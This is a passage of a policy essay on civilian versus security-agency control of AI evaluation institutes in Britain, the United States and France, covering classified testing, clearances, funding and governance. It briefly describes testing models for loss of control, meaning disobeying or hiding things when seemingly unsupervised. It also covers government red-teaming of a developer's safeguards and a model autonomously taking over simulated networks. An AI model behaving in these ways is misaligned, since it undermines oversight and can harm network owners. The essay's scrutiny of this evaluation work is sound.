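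The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, worries about a different conflict of interest, which arises when evaluators partner with industry. After AISI was renamed and partnered with Britain's defence scientists, AI Now's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, welcomed the signs that it might study the security risks of using frontier models in defence. But she feared superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security", after which officials would declare the models ready too soon. She wanted independent evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". AISI falls short of that standard even in a civilian department, because it relies on agreements with developers to get their models.

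Khlaaf is partly concerned about personal data inside the models. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argued that policymakers paid too much attention to the computing power behind a model and to limits on releasing its weights. Neither measure keeps sensitive data, such as information that identifies a person, from being used for military and surveillance purposes. This is a national security problem as well as a privacy one, because adversaries may be able to extract the data.

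In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Commenting on this arrangement, Caroline Siegel Singh, who manages a programme on AI at the Federation of American Scientists, said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" who would serve the public. Keeping CAISI out of the NSA would not secure this, since a White House can pressure a civilian agency too. The federation's own proposals are fairly favourable to the security services. One it has published keeps the aims of Trump's order but has NIST consult the NSA and then publish the criteria for "trusted partners", the outside organisations that get early access. The federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) is aimed at developers, whose safety claims rest on their own tests or on testers they have picked.

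### Does a security framing lower safety standards?

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that talk of an AI arms race weakens safety standards and so damages the national security it is supposed to protect.

The argument starts with ordinary safety engineering, in which engineers judge a system against a risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody has to act. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, developed this kind of analysis for nuclear power and suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in daily life. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure the risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. Later standards set failure rates for particular functions. At the strictest level of one scale, a safety system may fail at most once in every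 10,000 times it is needed.

Khlaaf and Myers West say that governments have set no such thresholds for AI, so developers and AI safety groups have introduced their own, vaguer methods. These include capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do in general, and a loose version of the "safety case", which in engineering is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. They argue that officials who fear China then accept these methods as good enough. As a result, armed forces adopt unreliable models that adversaries can attack, and the lower standards may spread to civilian infrastructure because military and civilian engineers borrow from each other.

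Engineering standards exist, and AI companies use some of the same terms differently. Google DeepMind, for example, described using a safety case to set a target, whereas an engineer uses one to show that a system meets a target. But this difference does not necessarily make the companies' method weaker. A capability evaluation can show whether a criminal could use a model to attack a hospital, which a failure rate for a targeting system built on that model cannot. The standard drops only if officials treat such an evaluation as proof that a system is fit for use.

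The evidence that officials have done this is thin. Khlaaf and Myers West describe Task Force Lima, a group in the US Defense Department that took the capability approach and ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experiments. They say AISI has taken a similar approach, but AISI does not certify any model as safe, let alone approve one for military use. One of the two AISI documents they cite, on safety cases, dates from August 2024, six months before the institute changed its name, so the name change did not cause any flaws in AISI's methods.

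The weakest step in Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is the claim that the arms race made anyone relax a standard, which they mostly assume. They quote speeches and opinion articles, including Vice-President Vance's dismissal of "hand-wringing about safety", but they do not identify a decision in which officials dropped an existing requirement because of China. They also do not compare agencies that talk about a race with agencies that don't. Their own history suggests that a country can fear a rival and still set strict standards, since Starr worked out his thresholds during the nuclear arms race, after helping to build the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

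The paper supports the final step of its argument, about the damage, with real examples. Researchers have extracted training data from models and shown that they can poison it, and Israeli forces used error-prone AI systems to help choose targets in Gaza. These cases show that the technology is vulnerable and that an army will use it anyway, but not that a security-minded evaluator was to blame. The paper's view that dangerous capabilities are largely speculative is also dated, since a year later Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network.

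Even if every step held, the argument would not favour a civilian institute in particular. Khlaaf and Myers West admire the older military standards and want defence officials to keep applying them. They do establish a useful warning for any evaluator, civilian or military, that a test of what a model can do does not justify relying on it.

### What a civilian parent does not guarantee

Civilian bodies also keep secrets. AISI withholds much of its research, and CAISI can test in classified settings. According to NIST, by May 2026 CAISI had evaluated some models that were still unreleased. CAISI was still in the Commerce Department when the White House told it to stop publishing its assessments. Being in a civilian department makes it easier for an institute to be open, but officials still have to allow it.

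The second problem is money. Transformer put CAISI's funds for 2026 at about $15 million, including a loan, and reported that a congressional spending ceiling had capped one attempt to raise its budget at $20 million. A draft bill would authorise $100 million. The shortage may already be affecting CAISI's work. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Both institutes are civilian, so the difference can't be due to one being part of a security agency. The Associated Press reported that some people think CAISI would gain prominence, and perhaps funding, by moving closer to the president.

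An underfunded institute also needs political support, and some of CAISI's comes from the companies it tests. OpenAI has asked the administration to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities. The request is legitimate, and developers may sincerely prefer a competent tester. But CAISI gets its models through voluntary agreements, and developers do not have to act on its findings. Its officials would need courage to publish a damning report on a company that can withhold its next model and is also lobbying for CAISI's budget. The NSA-led scheme is voluntary too, but the NSA does not depend on AI companies for its survival.

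An evaluator's parent department may have its own interest in the result. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, exists to promote economic growth, and that can conflict with delaying a profitable model. Transformer reported that some lawmakers had considered moving CAISI to the energy, state or defence department for this reason. Moving it to the defence department would replace one conflict of interest with another, because that department wants to use AI.

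In *Locked Down*, Leicht is a sympathetic critic of the security services. He thinks the risks are real and that the state will inevitably take more control of frontier AI. He warns against leaving it to the intelligence community, but he also warns against "capricious political appointees". The second warning applies to civilian agencies, which have many such appointees.

### How to check the case

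The claim that civilian institutes are more open is the easiest part of the case to check. If it is right, they should publish methods and results that the NSA would not, including some that embarrass developers or ministers, and outsiders should sometimes find errors in them. CAISI's silence since June 2026 is weaker evidence against the claim than it looks, because a security official, Sean Cairncross, was among those who ordered it.

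If security services narrow the range of harms an institute studies, work on bias and privacy should shrink only where those services gain influence. If it shrinks elsewhere too, Oduro is right that the problem is the framing, and moving the institute will not help.

Testing whether a security agency's own interest biases its evaluations requires having the agency and an independent body evaluate the same model. If the bias exists, an agency that wants to use the model should be more lenient than the independent body, slower to reveal the model's flaws, or keener to keep others from having it. If the two keep reaching the same verdict, there is little reason for this worry. Outsiders should also trust a civilian body's verdict more, especially abroad. Hickok expects very few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use.

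## The case for a civilian institute with formal security ties

In the middle position, a civilian institute makes the agreements with developers, runs most of the tests and publishes what it can. The security services help with particular risks, such as network attacks or nuclear weapons, by supplying knowledge of real attackers, testers with clearances and buildings approved for secret work, all of which the institute lacks. Britain's institute has worked roughly this way since 2023. The United States set out a detailed version in October 2024, and France announced its own in January 2025.

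Supporters can agree with the other two camps that some tests need secrets and that the public deserves reasons. But neither point covers everything an institute does. AISI could describe its simulated company network publicly, whereas nobody should publish the details of a test on nerve agents. If only part of the work is secret, a government can move that part into secure rooms and leave the rest outside.

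The range of risks is probably the best argument for this position. A new model may raise questions about hacking, pathogens and nuclear materials in the same week, and no single security agency knows about all three. The NSA understands hacking, while America's nuclear weapons specialists work for the Energy Department. Somebody has to collect the agencies' findings and take them to the developer, which would presumably rather deal with one office than several. A security agency could do this too, but it would often be judging risks outside its field.

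A drawback of this arrangement is that information has to cross an extra boundary. A tester with security clearance may learn something that colleagues at the institute are not allowed to know, and two bodies that test for the same risk may disagree. How much this matters depends on details that governments often leave vague.

| | Britain: AISI | United States: the 2024 plan | France: INESIA |
|---|---|---|---|
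| Who decides | Ministers set priorities; AISI runs the tests | CAISI for unclassified tests, the NSA for classified cyber tests, the Energy Department for nuclear ones | The prime minister's defence and security secretariat, jointly with the economy ministry |
| Who pays | The parent department, about £66 million a year; any contribution from security agencies is not public | Each agency, from its own budget | Apparently the member bodies; a separate budget is not public |
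| Who sees the results | Developers and government; the public sees a selection | Developers, other agencies and the president's national security adviser; no duty to publish | Not public |
| What the security partner can veto | Not public | Nothing in CAISI's own tests, but agencies could hold back classified results | Not public; as joint head, the secretariat can presumably block plans |

### Britain: several partners and little on paper

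The letter that Kyle sent to a parliamentary committee in February 2025 is probably the fullest official account of AISI's security ties, and it covers them in a few sentences. The NCSC and the defence ministry's laboratory, Dstl, lend their expertise. AISI also works with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership of government agencies, universities and companies, and with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Kyle had just created a team inside AISI to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, so this tie concerns ordinary crime as well as threats to the state.

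The letter also shows that a civilian minister, whoever had advised him, set AISI's priorities. Kyle wrote that he had "instructed" AISI to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, whether or not the developer lets people download them. The current minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, attends cabinet and splits his job between the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

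Adam Beaumont, a GCHQ official, ran the institute as interim director for about a year. He started in about September 2025, judging by Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, and returned to GCHQ in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw his appointment as a step away from safety and towards security and defence.

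Beaumont came from GCHQ but worked under Oliver Ilott, a senior civil servant in the science department. A government page, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, shows that Ilott was responsible for AISI. Ilott, who had earlier worked on Brexit and the pandemic, was AISI's founding director, and Beaumont had replaced him in that post. The government does not seem to have published the terms of Beaumont's move, such as whether he was formally on loan or who paid him.

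The AI Security Institute (AISI) has some freedom because it has its own money. Its annual budget comes with what it calls long-term resourcing commitments, and with priority access to the government's research computers. The Indian Express put the total backing at £360 million. An institute that can pay its own scientists and run its own tests can turn down a partner's request. AISI would be in a weaker position to refuse if GCHQ owned the computers.

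Security partners get more than the published reports. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) mentions several exercises and briefings in which AISI helped national security officials and other departments plan for new AI capabilities and practise for a crisis. By then AISI had tested more than 30 models and had just published a report on the trends across two years of testing. Outsiders cannot tell how much the briefings covered beyond that report.

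The government has published no rule that lets the NCSC or Dstl stop a test or a report, but they probably have a narrower power. By long-standing practice, an agency that supplies a secret controls who else may see it, so it could block any passage that would reveal it. It could also stop supplying secrets. Every version of the middle position has this problem, though an institute can reduce it by putting classified findings in a separate annex and writing the main report without them.

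### The United States: a written division of labour

The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) made CAISI the government's main contact for AI developers. CAISI was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release, covering cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act on their own. Where appropriate, the tests were also to cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression.

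Other agencies were to add classified tests in their own fields. The NSA had 120 days to develop fast, systematic tests of whether a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department also had 120 days to start building tests for nuclear and radiological risks. It then had to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model.

Tests for chemical and biological weapons risks were harder to assign. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and CAISI had 210 days to write a plan for future classified tests, including safeguards so that nobody would mistake them for an American weapons programme. That risk is real because testing whether a model can help design a weapon involves some of the same work as designing one. A civilian institute's involvement might reassure other countries a little, although they still could not see the tests.

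The memorandum also required any agency that tested a model to share the results with CAISI within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, CAISI would normally tell the developer. CAISI had to report to the president at least once a year, through his national security adviser. These rules were meant to give the civilian body the widest view of test results, but the exception for classified material could leave it with an agency's conclusion and none of the supporting evidence.

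Another clause kept CAISI out of purchasing. An agency that wanted a model for national security work had to evaluate it for that purpose itself. This separated CAISI's judgement of a model's danger from the government's wish to use it, although the two were still not separated inside the NSA.

The memorandum had no procedure for a case in which CAISI and the NSA both tested a model's hacking skills and reached different conclusions. It also did not require anyone to publish test results, although a civilian lead made publication possible and the president could have required it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either. Only Congress can provide new money, so each agency had to pay for its new tasks from its existing budget.

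The TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce was the main attempt to make the plan work day to day. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it in November 2024, with CAISI as chair. The first members were the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. Each was to lend experts and equipment. Together they would design new tests, attack models to find weaknesses, and write joint risk assessments.

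By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, and NIST reported that they regularly gave CAISI feedback. This fits the middle position, in which specialists work with the civilian body but remain employed by their own agencies. But NIST does not appear to have published the taskforce's rules or a list of its joint assessments, so it is unclear how much power CAISI had as chair, and whether it could overrule the NSA or ever tried to.

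The plan lasted just over 19 months, until President Trump signed a new memorandum on 5 June 2026 that rescinded and replaced Biden's. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called the old one outdated and a burden on AI adoption. Biden had addressed his memorandum to the commerce secretary, among many others, but the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) does not list the commerce secretary as an addressee. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), the new memorandum's orders go to the Defense Department, the director of national intelligence, the NSA and the government's budget and personnel offices, and they mostly concern how national security agencies buy, use and protect AI.

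Executive Order 14409, signed three days earlier, had already given the NSA's director the final decision on which models count as covered frontier models. A summary by IAPS, an American think tank, lists the Commerce Department, through NIST, among those consulted on the test and its threshold, but not among those consulted on the decision about each model.

### France: a security body at the top from the start

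In January 2025 the French government formed INESIA from four existing bodies: the cyber defence agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national metrology laboratory, and an office of data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms. The last three are civilian scientific or technical bodies.

The prime minister's defence and security secretariat has more power over the group than a count of the members suggests. It steers the group jointly with the economy ministry, controls ANSSI, one of the four members, and is responsible for the government's rules on protecting secrets. The economy ministry's own links to the metrology laboratory and the data scientists may balance this in practice. The government does not appear to have said who decides if the secretariat and the ministry disagree, who receives the results first, or whether either can stop a publication.

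Joint steering has the advantage of being more transparent than Britain's arrangement. The founding announcement shows that a security body shares control, and a French member of parliament knows which two offices to question. France also saved money and time by starting with laboratories that already had staff. But four bodies with other duties may give AI testing less attention than one institute dedicated to it.

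### A proposal for outside assessors

The American arrangement since June 2026 reverses these roles, with a security agency leading and civilians consulted. Mingyan Liu, who suggests a way to correct this in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. If the standard is wrong, no outsider with the right expertise is in a position to catch the mistake.

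Liu's first remedy uses federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit laboratories that work almost entirely for a government sponsor, in several cases the Defense Department. She names centres at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. The department would appoint suitable centres as third-party assessors of the standards for evaluating frontier models, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the American government's programme for approving cloud services. Under FedRAMP, outside assessors check a service and officials then decide whether to authorise it.

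One reason for choosing the centres is that they already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies concerned, so classified material would not have to go anywhere new. Another is that their sponsors restrict their outside work, so they do not rely on fees from AI companies and have no stake in whether a particular model gets the label.

Liu's second remedy addresses the order's lack of public criteria for choosing the trusted partners. She wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, after consulting the directors of the NSA and CISA. A regional power company could then see whether it qualifies, and a rejected company could use the criteria to contest the decision.

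Liu accepts that an extra assessor takes time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have contracts with the Defense Department. That seems right if the centres review the benchmark once and then check it occasionally. If they had to review every model, the delay could be more serious, because the government has at most 30 days with a covered model before trusted partners get it.

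A bigger weakness is that the assessors, though they do not need the developers' money, do need the Defense Department's, and the NSA is part of that department. A laboratory that depends on a sponsor for next year's contract may hesitate to report that the sponsor's benchmark is poor. The assessors also could not overrule anyone. Their advice would still be better than no outside check, especially on technical mistakes that the NSA would want to fix. But the public would have to take their advice on trust unless the centres could publish at least their conclusions.

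Another proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would put more expertise on the civilian side by creating a centre of the same legal type under the Commerce Department. The centre would work on measuring and evaluating models, and could recruit from the same pool of people as the AI companies, which ordinary government offices struggle to do.

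### Can ties grow into control without a decision?

Critics of the middle position can object that it may not last, because AISI could gradually lose its independence without anyone deciding that GCHQ should run it. An intelligence official could come on loan and become director, joint exercises could start to shape the research programme, and staff could learn which findings make a partner uncomfortable. After a few years, the institute could need secrets that it can get from only one source. Each step would look sensible at the time, but by the end the institute would be civilian mainly in name.

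Testing this requires distinguishing influence from control. A security partner that blocks the release of its own secrets has influence, which any institute that handles secrets must accept. The partner has control if it can choose the institute's director, or if it can stop a test or a report that contains none of its secrets.

Britain has gone through much of the sequence that critics describe. GCHQ's director joined the advisory board, the institute changed its name and dropped some of its subjects, and a GCHQ official took charge. None of this needed a vote in Parliament. The most worrying detail, though small, is that AISI confirmed Beaumont's appointment only after Transformer asked about it. If the public has to find out from a reporter that the institute has a new head, people are unlikely to notice a change in who clears its reports.

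The next year, however, Beaumont was succeeded by Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped set up AISI. Nate Burnikell, who came from the science department, became chief strategy officer. The two men were AISI's directors by the time they wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which briefed Burnham on the growing risks from AI. Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

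This suggests that a tie through people can weaken as well as strengthen, though it is only one case, and an interim director eventually has to leave. AISI's new links are mostly to the prime minister's staff. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that Leung would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. No public evidence shows that GCHQ has ever stopped an AISI report that contained no GCHQ secrets, but such evidence would be hard to find because AISI's rules on clearance are not public.

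The American case fits the objection less well. CAISI lost its leading role through two documents the president signed within a week, not through a slow build-up of favours and secondments. Security officials were among those who told CAISI to stop publishing. A formal division of labour did not protect the civilian side, because one president's memorandum can undo another's. It did make the loss easy to see, since the commerce secretary appears in the 2024 text but is missing from the 2026 one.

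Britain has no comparable document, so supporters of its arrangement have good reason to want one. It could limit the length of secondments and specify who approves reports and what a partner may ask AISI to remove. A law would be harder to revoke than a memorandum, but Parliament would have to agree on the details.

Written rules would still not help an institute that cannot run its own tests. AISI can run its own cyber tests and argue with the NCSC about the results. CAISI has a fraction of AISI's funding, and if the NSA gives it a classified verdict without the evidence, it can do little but accept or ignore it.

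## Whether good testing needs classified knowledge

A classified verdict without its supporting evidence is a serious problem for some risks and a minor one for others. To judge whether a model can help build a nuclear bomb, a tester has to know a good deal about building one, and governments keep most of that knowledge secret. Testing whether a model deceives its operators requires no state secrets. The table lists what a tester has to know about five risks. The entries are judgements, since no government has published such a list.

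| Risk | What a tester must know | Is it classified? | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Which answers about weapon design and materials are correct | Mostly, beyond the basic physics | The US Energy Department's laboratories; in Britain, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which the defence ministry owns |
| Cyberattack | How to break into networks; how well real targets are defended; what attackers can already do | The methods are mostly public; the rest is partly secret | Security companies, AISI, GCHQ (including the NCSC), the NSA |
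| Biological and chemical weapons | Which steps defeat a novice, and whether a model gets the novice past them | The science is mostly public; work on weapons and intelligence on likely users are secret | University and industry scientists; defence laboratories such as Britain's Dstl |
| Loss of control | How developers trained the model, and how it behaves when it seems unsupervised | Hardly any, though much is commercially confidential | Developers, academic researchers, AISI |
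| Mass persuasion | How far a model shifts people's opinions; what covert campaigns are doing | The first is public; the second is partly secret | Social scientists, social media companies, security services |

Much of what testers keep confidential is not classified, and nobody needs a security clearance to handle it. This includes training methods, which developers guard as trade secrets, and test questions, which testers hide so that developers cannot train models on them.

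### Nuclear weapons

WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan* points out that the basic science of nuclear weapons is 80 years old and that North Korea built them without a chatbot. The details of modern designs, however, are classified. A model's description of part of a weapon is dangerous mainly if it is correct, and a company's staff lack the classified information needed to check it. Even a government expert who confirms the model's answer may create new classified information by doing so.

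The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for America's nuclear weapons, has the classified knowledge needed to check a model's answers about them. In April 2024 its experts began trying to get dangerous information out of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and they later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a Top Secret computing environment, and Anthropic believes nobody had used a frontier model in one before.

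The two partners do not appear to have published what the experts got out of the models. They did describe a tool that came out of the work, a classifier that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic announced it in August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how the company and the NNSA made their classifier. After a year of testing, the NNSA listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and they used it to build the classifier. Testing the classifier was harder, because the NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to reveal its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts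 from the NNSA and generated more, over 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct, so roughly three-quarters of the prompts must have been harmful. If the set had a little over 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and with a sample that small the true false-alarm rate could still be 3% or 4%. False alarms at that rate would matter in practice because nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear topics is innocent.

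When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some real users who were only discussing the news. Anthropic corrected this with a second step that reviews several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. All of this is Anthropic's account of its own product, though the NNSA checked the labels.

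The project is good evidence that testers need classified knowledge for this risk, and that they can make use of it without having access to it themselves. The NNSA kept its secrets and shared a list that people without its clearances could use, and Anthropic offered the method to other developers through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The main drawback is the delay, with about 16 months between the first tests and the announcement. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the list is good.

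### Cyberattack

Most of the knowledge needed to test a model's hacking skill is free or for sale, because companies routinely pay people to break into their networks. AISI's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview shows that a civilian body can do useful testing with this knowledge. Nothing in the published account depends on a secret, and defenders learned a good deal from it within a week of Anthropic's announcement, although AISI may have had the model for longer.

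The AI Security Institute (AISI) had been building increasingly difficult cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with older models. Two years earlier, the best models could barely do beginners' tasks. AISI explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack, gave it network access, and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) on each attempt. The model was still improving at that limit, so the scores probably understate what it can do. AISI could probably have learned more by paying for more computing, without help from GCHQ.

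AISI learned more a month later anyway, when a newer version of Mythos Preview took over its simulated company network in 6 out of 10 attempts, up from 3. The model also took over the industrial network in 3 out of 10 attempts, which no model had managed before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). AISI has had to keep revising its estimate of how quickly models' cyber capabilities double, from every eight months in November 2025 to every 4.7 months by February 2026, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

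Outsiders could check whether the alarm about Mythos was justified because so much of the evidence was public. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled that evidence after sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. The research group found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear gain in its ability to find them.

Classified knowledge could still improve testing, first by providing better targets. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders. It plans to build some with monitoring and live responses to attacks, which takes skill and money but no clearance, since ordinary companies defend themselves in the same ways. But AISI cannot build a faithful copy of a classified military network. If Senator Warner's second-hand account of Mythos breaking into classified systems is right, that is more alarming than anything in AISI's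 report, and only people with clearances could have discovered it.

Threat data might help too. If GCHQ knew that a criminal gang often gets into networks but rarely manages to move through them, AISI could give more weight to that second stage. Unpatched software flaws that only an agency knows about would also make an excellent test, because no model can have read about them in training. But using them would mean showing them to a model, and the agency might well refuse.

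Nobody outside government can say how much these additions improve testing. The NSA has a key role in the American testing programme, but its deputy director did not say which companies take part, according to the news site Government Executive. The agency also does not appear to have published any results to compare with AISI's.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The DualChem benchmark shows how much testers can do with unclassified chemistry. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed it with CAISI and published it in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules. Experts selected the questions, and doctoral-level evaluators reviewed them. Most concern procedures that could be used for good or harm, whereas earlier benchmarks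 relied on openly harmful requests.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models on questions it withholds from developers. The models typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about two-thirds. More worryingly, they usually answered questions even when they had identified them as potentially dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

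A score of 67% does not show whether a novice could get closer to a weapon. That depends on where people usually fail, which might be in buying an ingredient, keeping a microbe alive or spreading the finished product. Scientists can study some of this openly by watching novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without a model's help. The defence laboratories know more about the later steps, and could share much of that knowledge by telling testers which questions matter without explaining why.

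AISI, a civilian institute, has gone further and put cleared people on its own staff to work on chemical and biological risks. The team includes virologists, bacteriologists and machine learning engineers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio*. Members must pass Developed Vetting, the highest level of British clearance, or at least be prepared to, because the work is sensitive, according to the institute's *Research Scientist*, a recruitment notice for the team.

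### Loss of control and mass persuasion

To study loss of control, a tester typically puts a model in a situation where it could disobey or hide something, and watches what it does. The tester needs to run the model many times, read its intermediate reasoning and know how the developer trained it. It is hard to think of a classified fact that would change the result, although an intelligence officer who has caught double agents might suggest clever tests.

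Developers have most of the knowledge that good testing needs. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes related work in which the two institutes tried to get past the company's defences against misuse. Anthropic gave them versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, internal documents on how the safeguards worked, and live scores from its classifiers. It found that this deeper access helped the institutes find more sophisticated weaknesses. Anthropic also values government testers' expertise in intelligence analysis and in working out what attackers might try, when they combine it with machine learning skills. The company has reasons to be polite about its government partners, but its account of what each side contributes seems right.

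Testing persuasion needs little classified knowledge either. Researchers can show volunteers arguments written by a model and by people, and measure how much each changes their minds. The AI Security Institute's Societal Resilience team studies how advanced models affect people and society, according to the institute's document *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards*.

Security services know things about covert campaigns that experiments with volunteers cannot reveal. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), from the parliamentarians who oversee Britain's agencies, mentions a Russian cyber unit that persistently tried to steal and leak material on British politics. But the government had publicly named that unit in December 2023, and social media companies can see a good deal of such activity on their own platforms. Warnings from the agencies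 would probably give testers enough information. An intelligence agency that ran persuasion experiments on the British public would also have to justify doing so.

### What CAISI's record reveals

Little is public about CAISI's 40-odd evaluations, which should be the best evidence on how much classified knowledge helps testing, because the centre can test in both open and classified settings. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and evaluators from across government may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also cover assessments after a model's release.

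NIST's account does not include the number of evaluations done in classified settings, the agencies that sent testers, or any case in which classified information changed a result. "May participate" could mean that outside experts joined every test or hardly any. CAISI is short of money, so it may borrow experts partly because it cannot afford to hire its own.

A list of the evaluations would help a great deal if it gave the risk tested, the setting and whether classified information changed the conclusion. It could leave out the models' names and the findings. If the classified tests had repeatedly caught dangers that the open ones missed, the security agencies would have a strong argument that they have not yet made in public.

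### What clearances cost in staff

The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for most technical posts and sponsor their visas, and some posts need no vetting, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Its chemical and biological team faces tighter limits on whom it can hire, and at least one engineering post there is open only to UK nationals. Under GCHQ's *How to Apply*, every applicant must be a British citizen, must pass Developed Vetting, and will usually need to have lived in Britain for seven of the previous ten years. The United States likewise normally gives clearances only to its own citizens.

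Residence rules are less rigid than they look. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Expression of Interest* asks candidates for Developed Vetting to have spent five of the last ten years in Britain, while another of its notices mentions around ten years. A researcher who first moved to London last year would still not meet either requirement. AISI does not appear to publish how many of its scientists are foreign, which would be the most useful figure here.

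Pay is harder to compare because GCHQ's guidance for applicants gives no salaries. AISI offers between £65,000 and £145,000 for chemical and biological posts. The top figure combines a civil service salary of £76,475 with a special technical allowance of £68,525. *GCHQ headcount shrinks amid recruitment and retention challenges* (Wood, 2023) lists slow hiring and the gap between public and private pay for cyber specialists among the reasons why the agency struggled to attract and keep people. GCHQ could presumably pay AI researchers an allowance like AISI's, so secrecy does not make low pay unavoidable.

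Slow hiring may be harder to avoid. GCHQ hired 386 people in the year to March 2022, against a target of 739, and 586 the next year, against a target of 820. The Intelligence and Security Committee reports that GCHQ cut the second target to 601 during the year because it lacked the capacity to recruit and vet people. These figures are several years old and cover the whole agency, most of which does not work on AI. But an institute inside GCHQ would have had to rely on the same recruitment and vetting capacity.

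British vetting has improved since then. Officials aim to finish 85% of Developed Vetting cases within 95 days, but in April 2022 they finished only 7% in that time, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*. A repair programme began in 2023, and Jarvis (2025), in *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, told Parliament that the service was meeting all its targets again. He repeated this in April 2026 but declined to give detailed figures, so outsiders cannot check how long an AI researcher waits.

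American figures are more detailed and more confusing. Contractors wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance, according to the recruitment site ClearanceJobs. That includes 20 days to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, the officials in charge of reforming the system, puts investigations for the most sensitive posts at only 60 days, down from 157. But that figure covers only the fastest 90% of cases and leaves out the decision that follows. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that average times for first Top Secret clearances grew longer between 2022 and 2025.

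The Performance Accountability Council estimates, from incomplete data, that about 80% of people going through American vetting can start work before the final decision. That helps an institute whose work is mostly unclassified, because a new tester can do useful work while waiting, but it helps less if nearly all the work is secret. The average contractor waits eight months for a clearance. If models' cyber capabilities double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, they more than triple in that time.

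### Borrowing the knowledge or moving the institute

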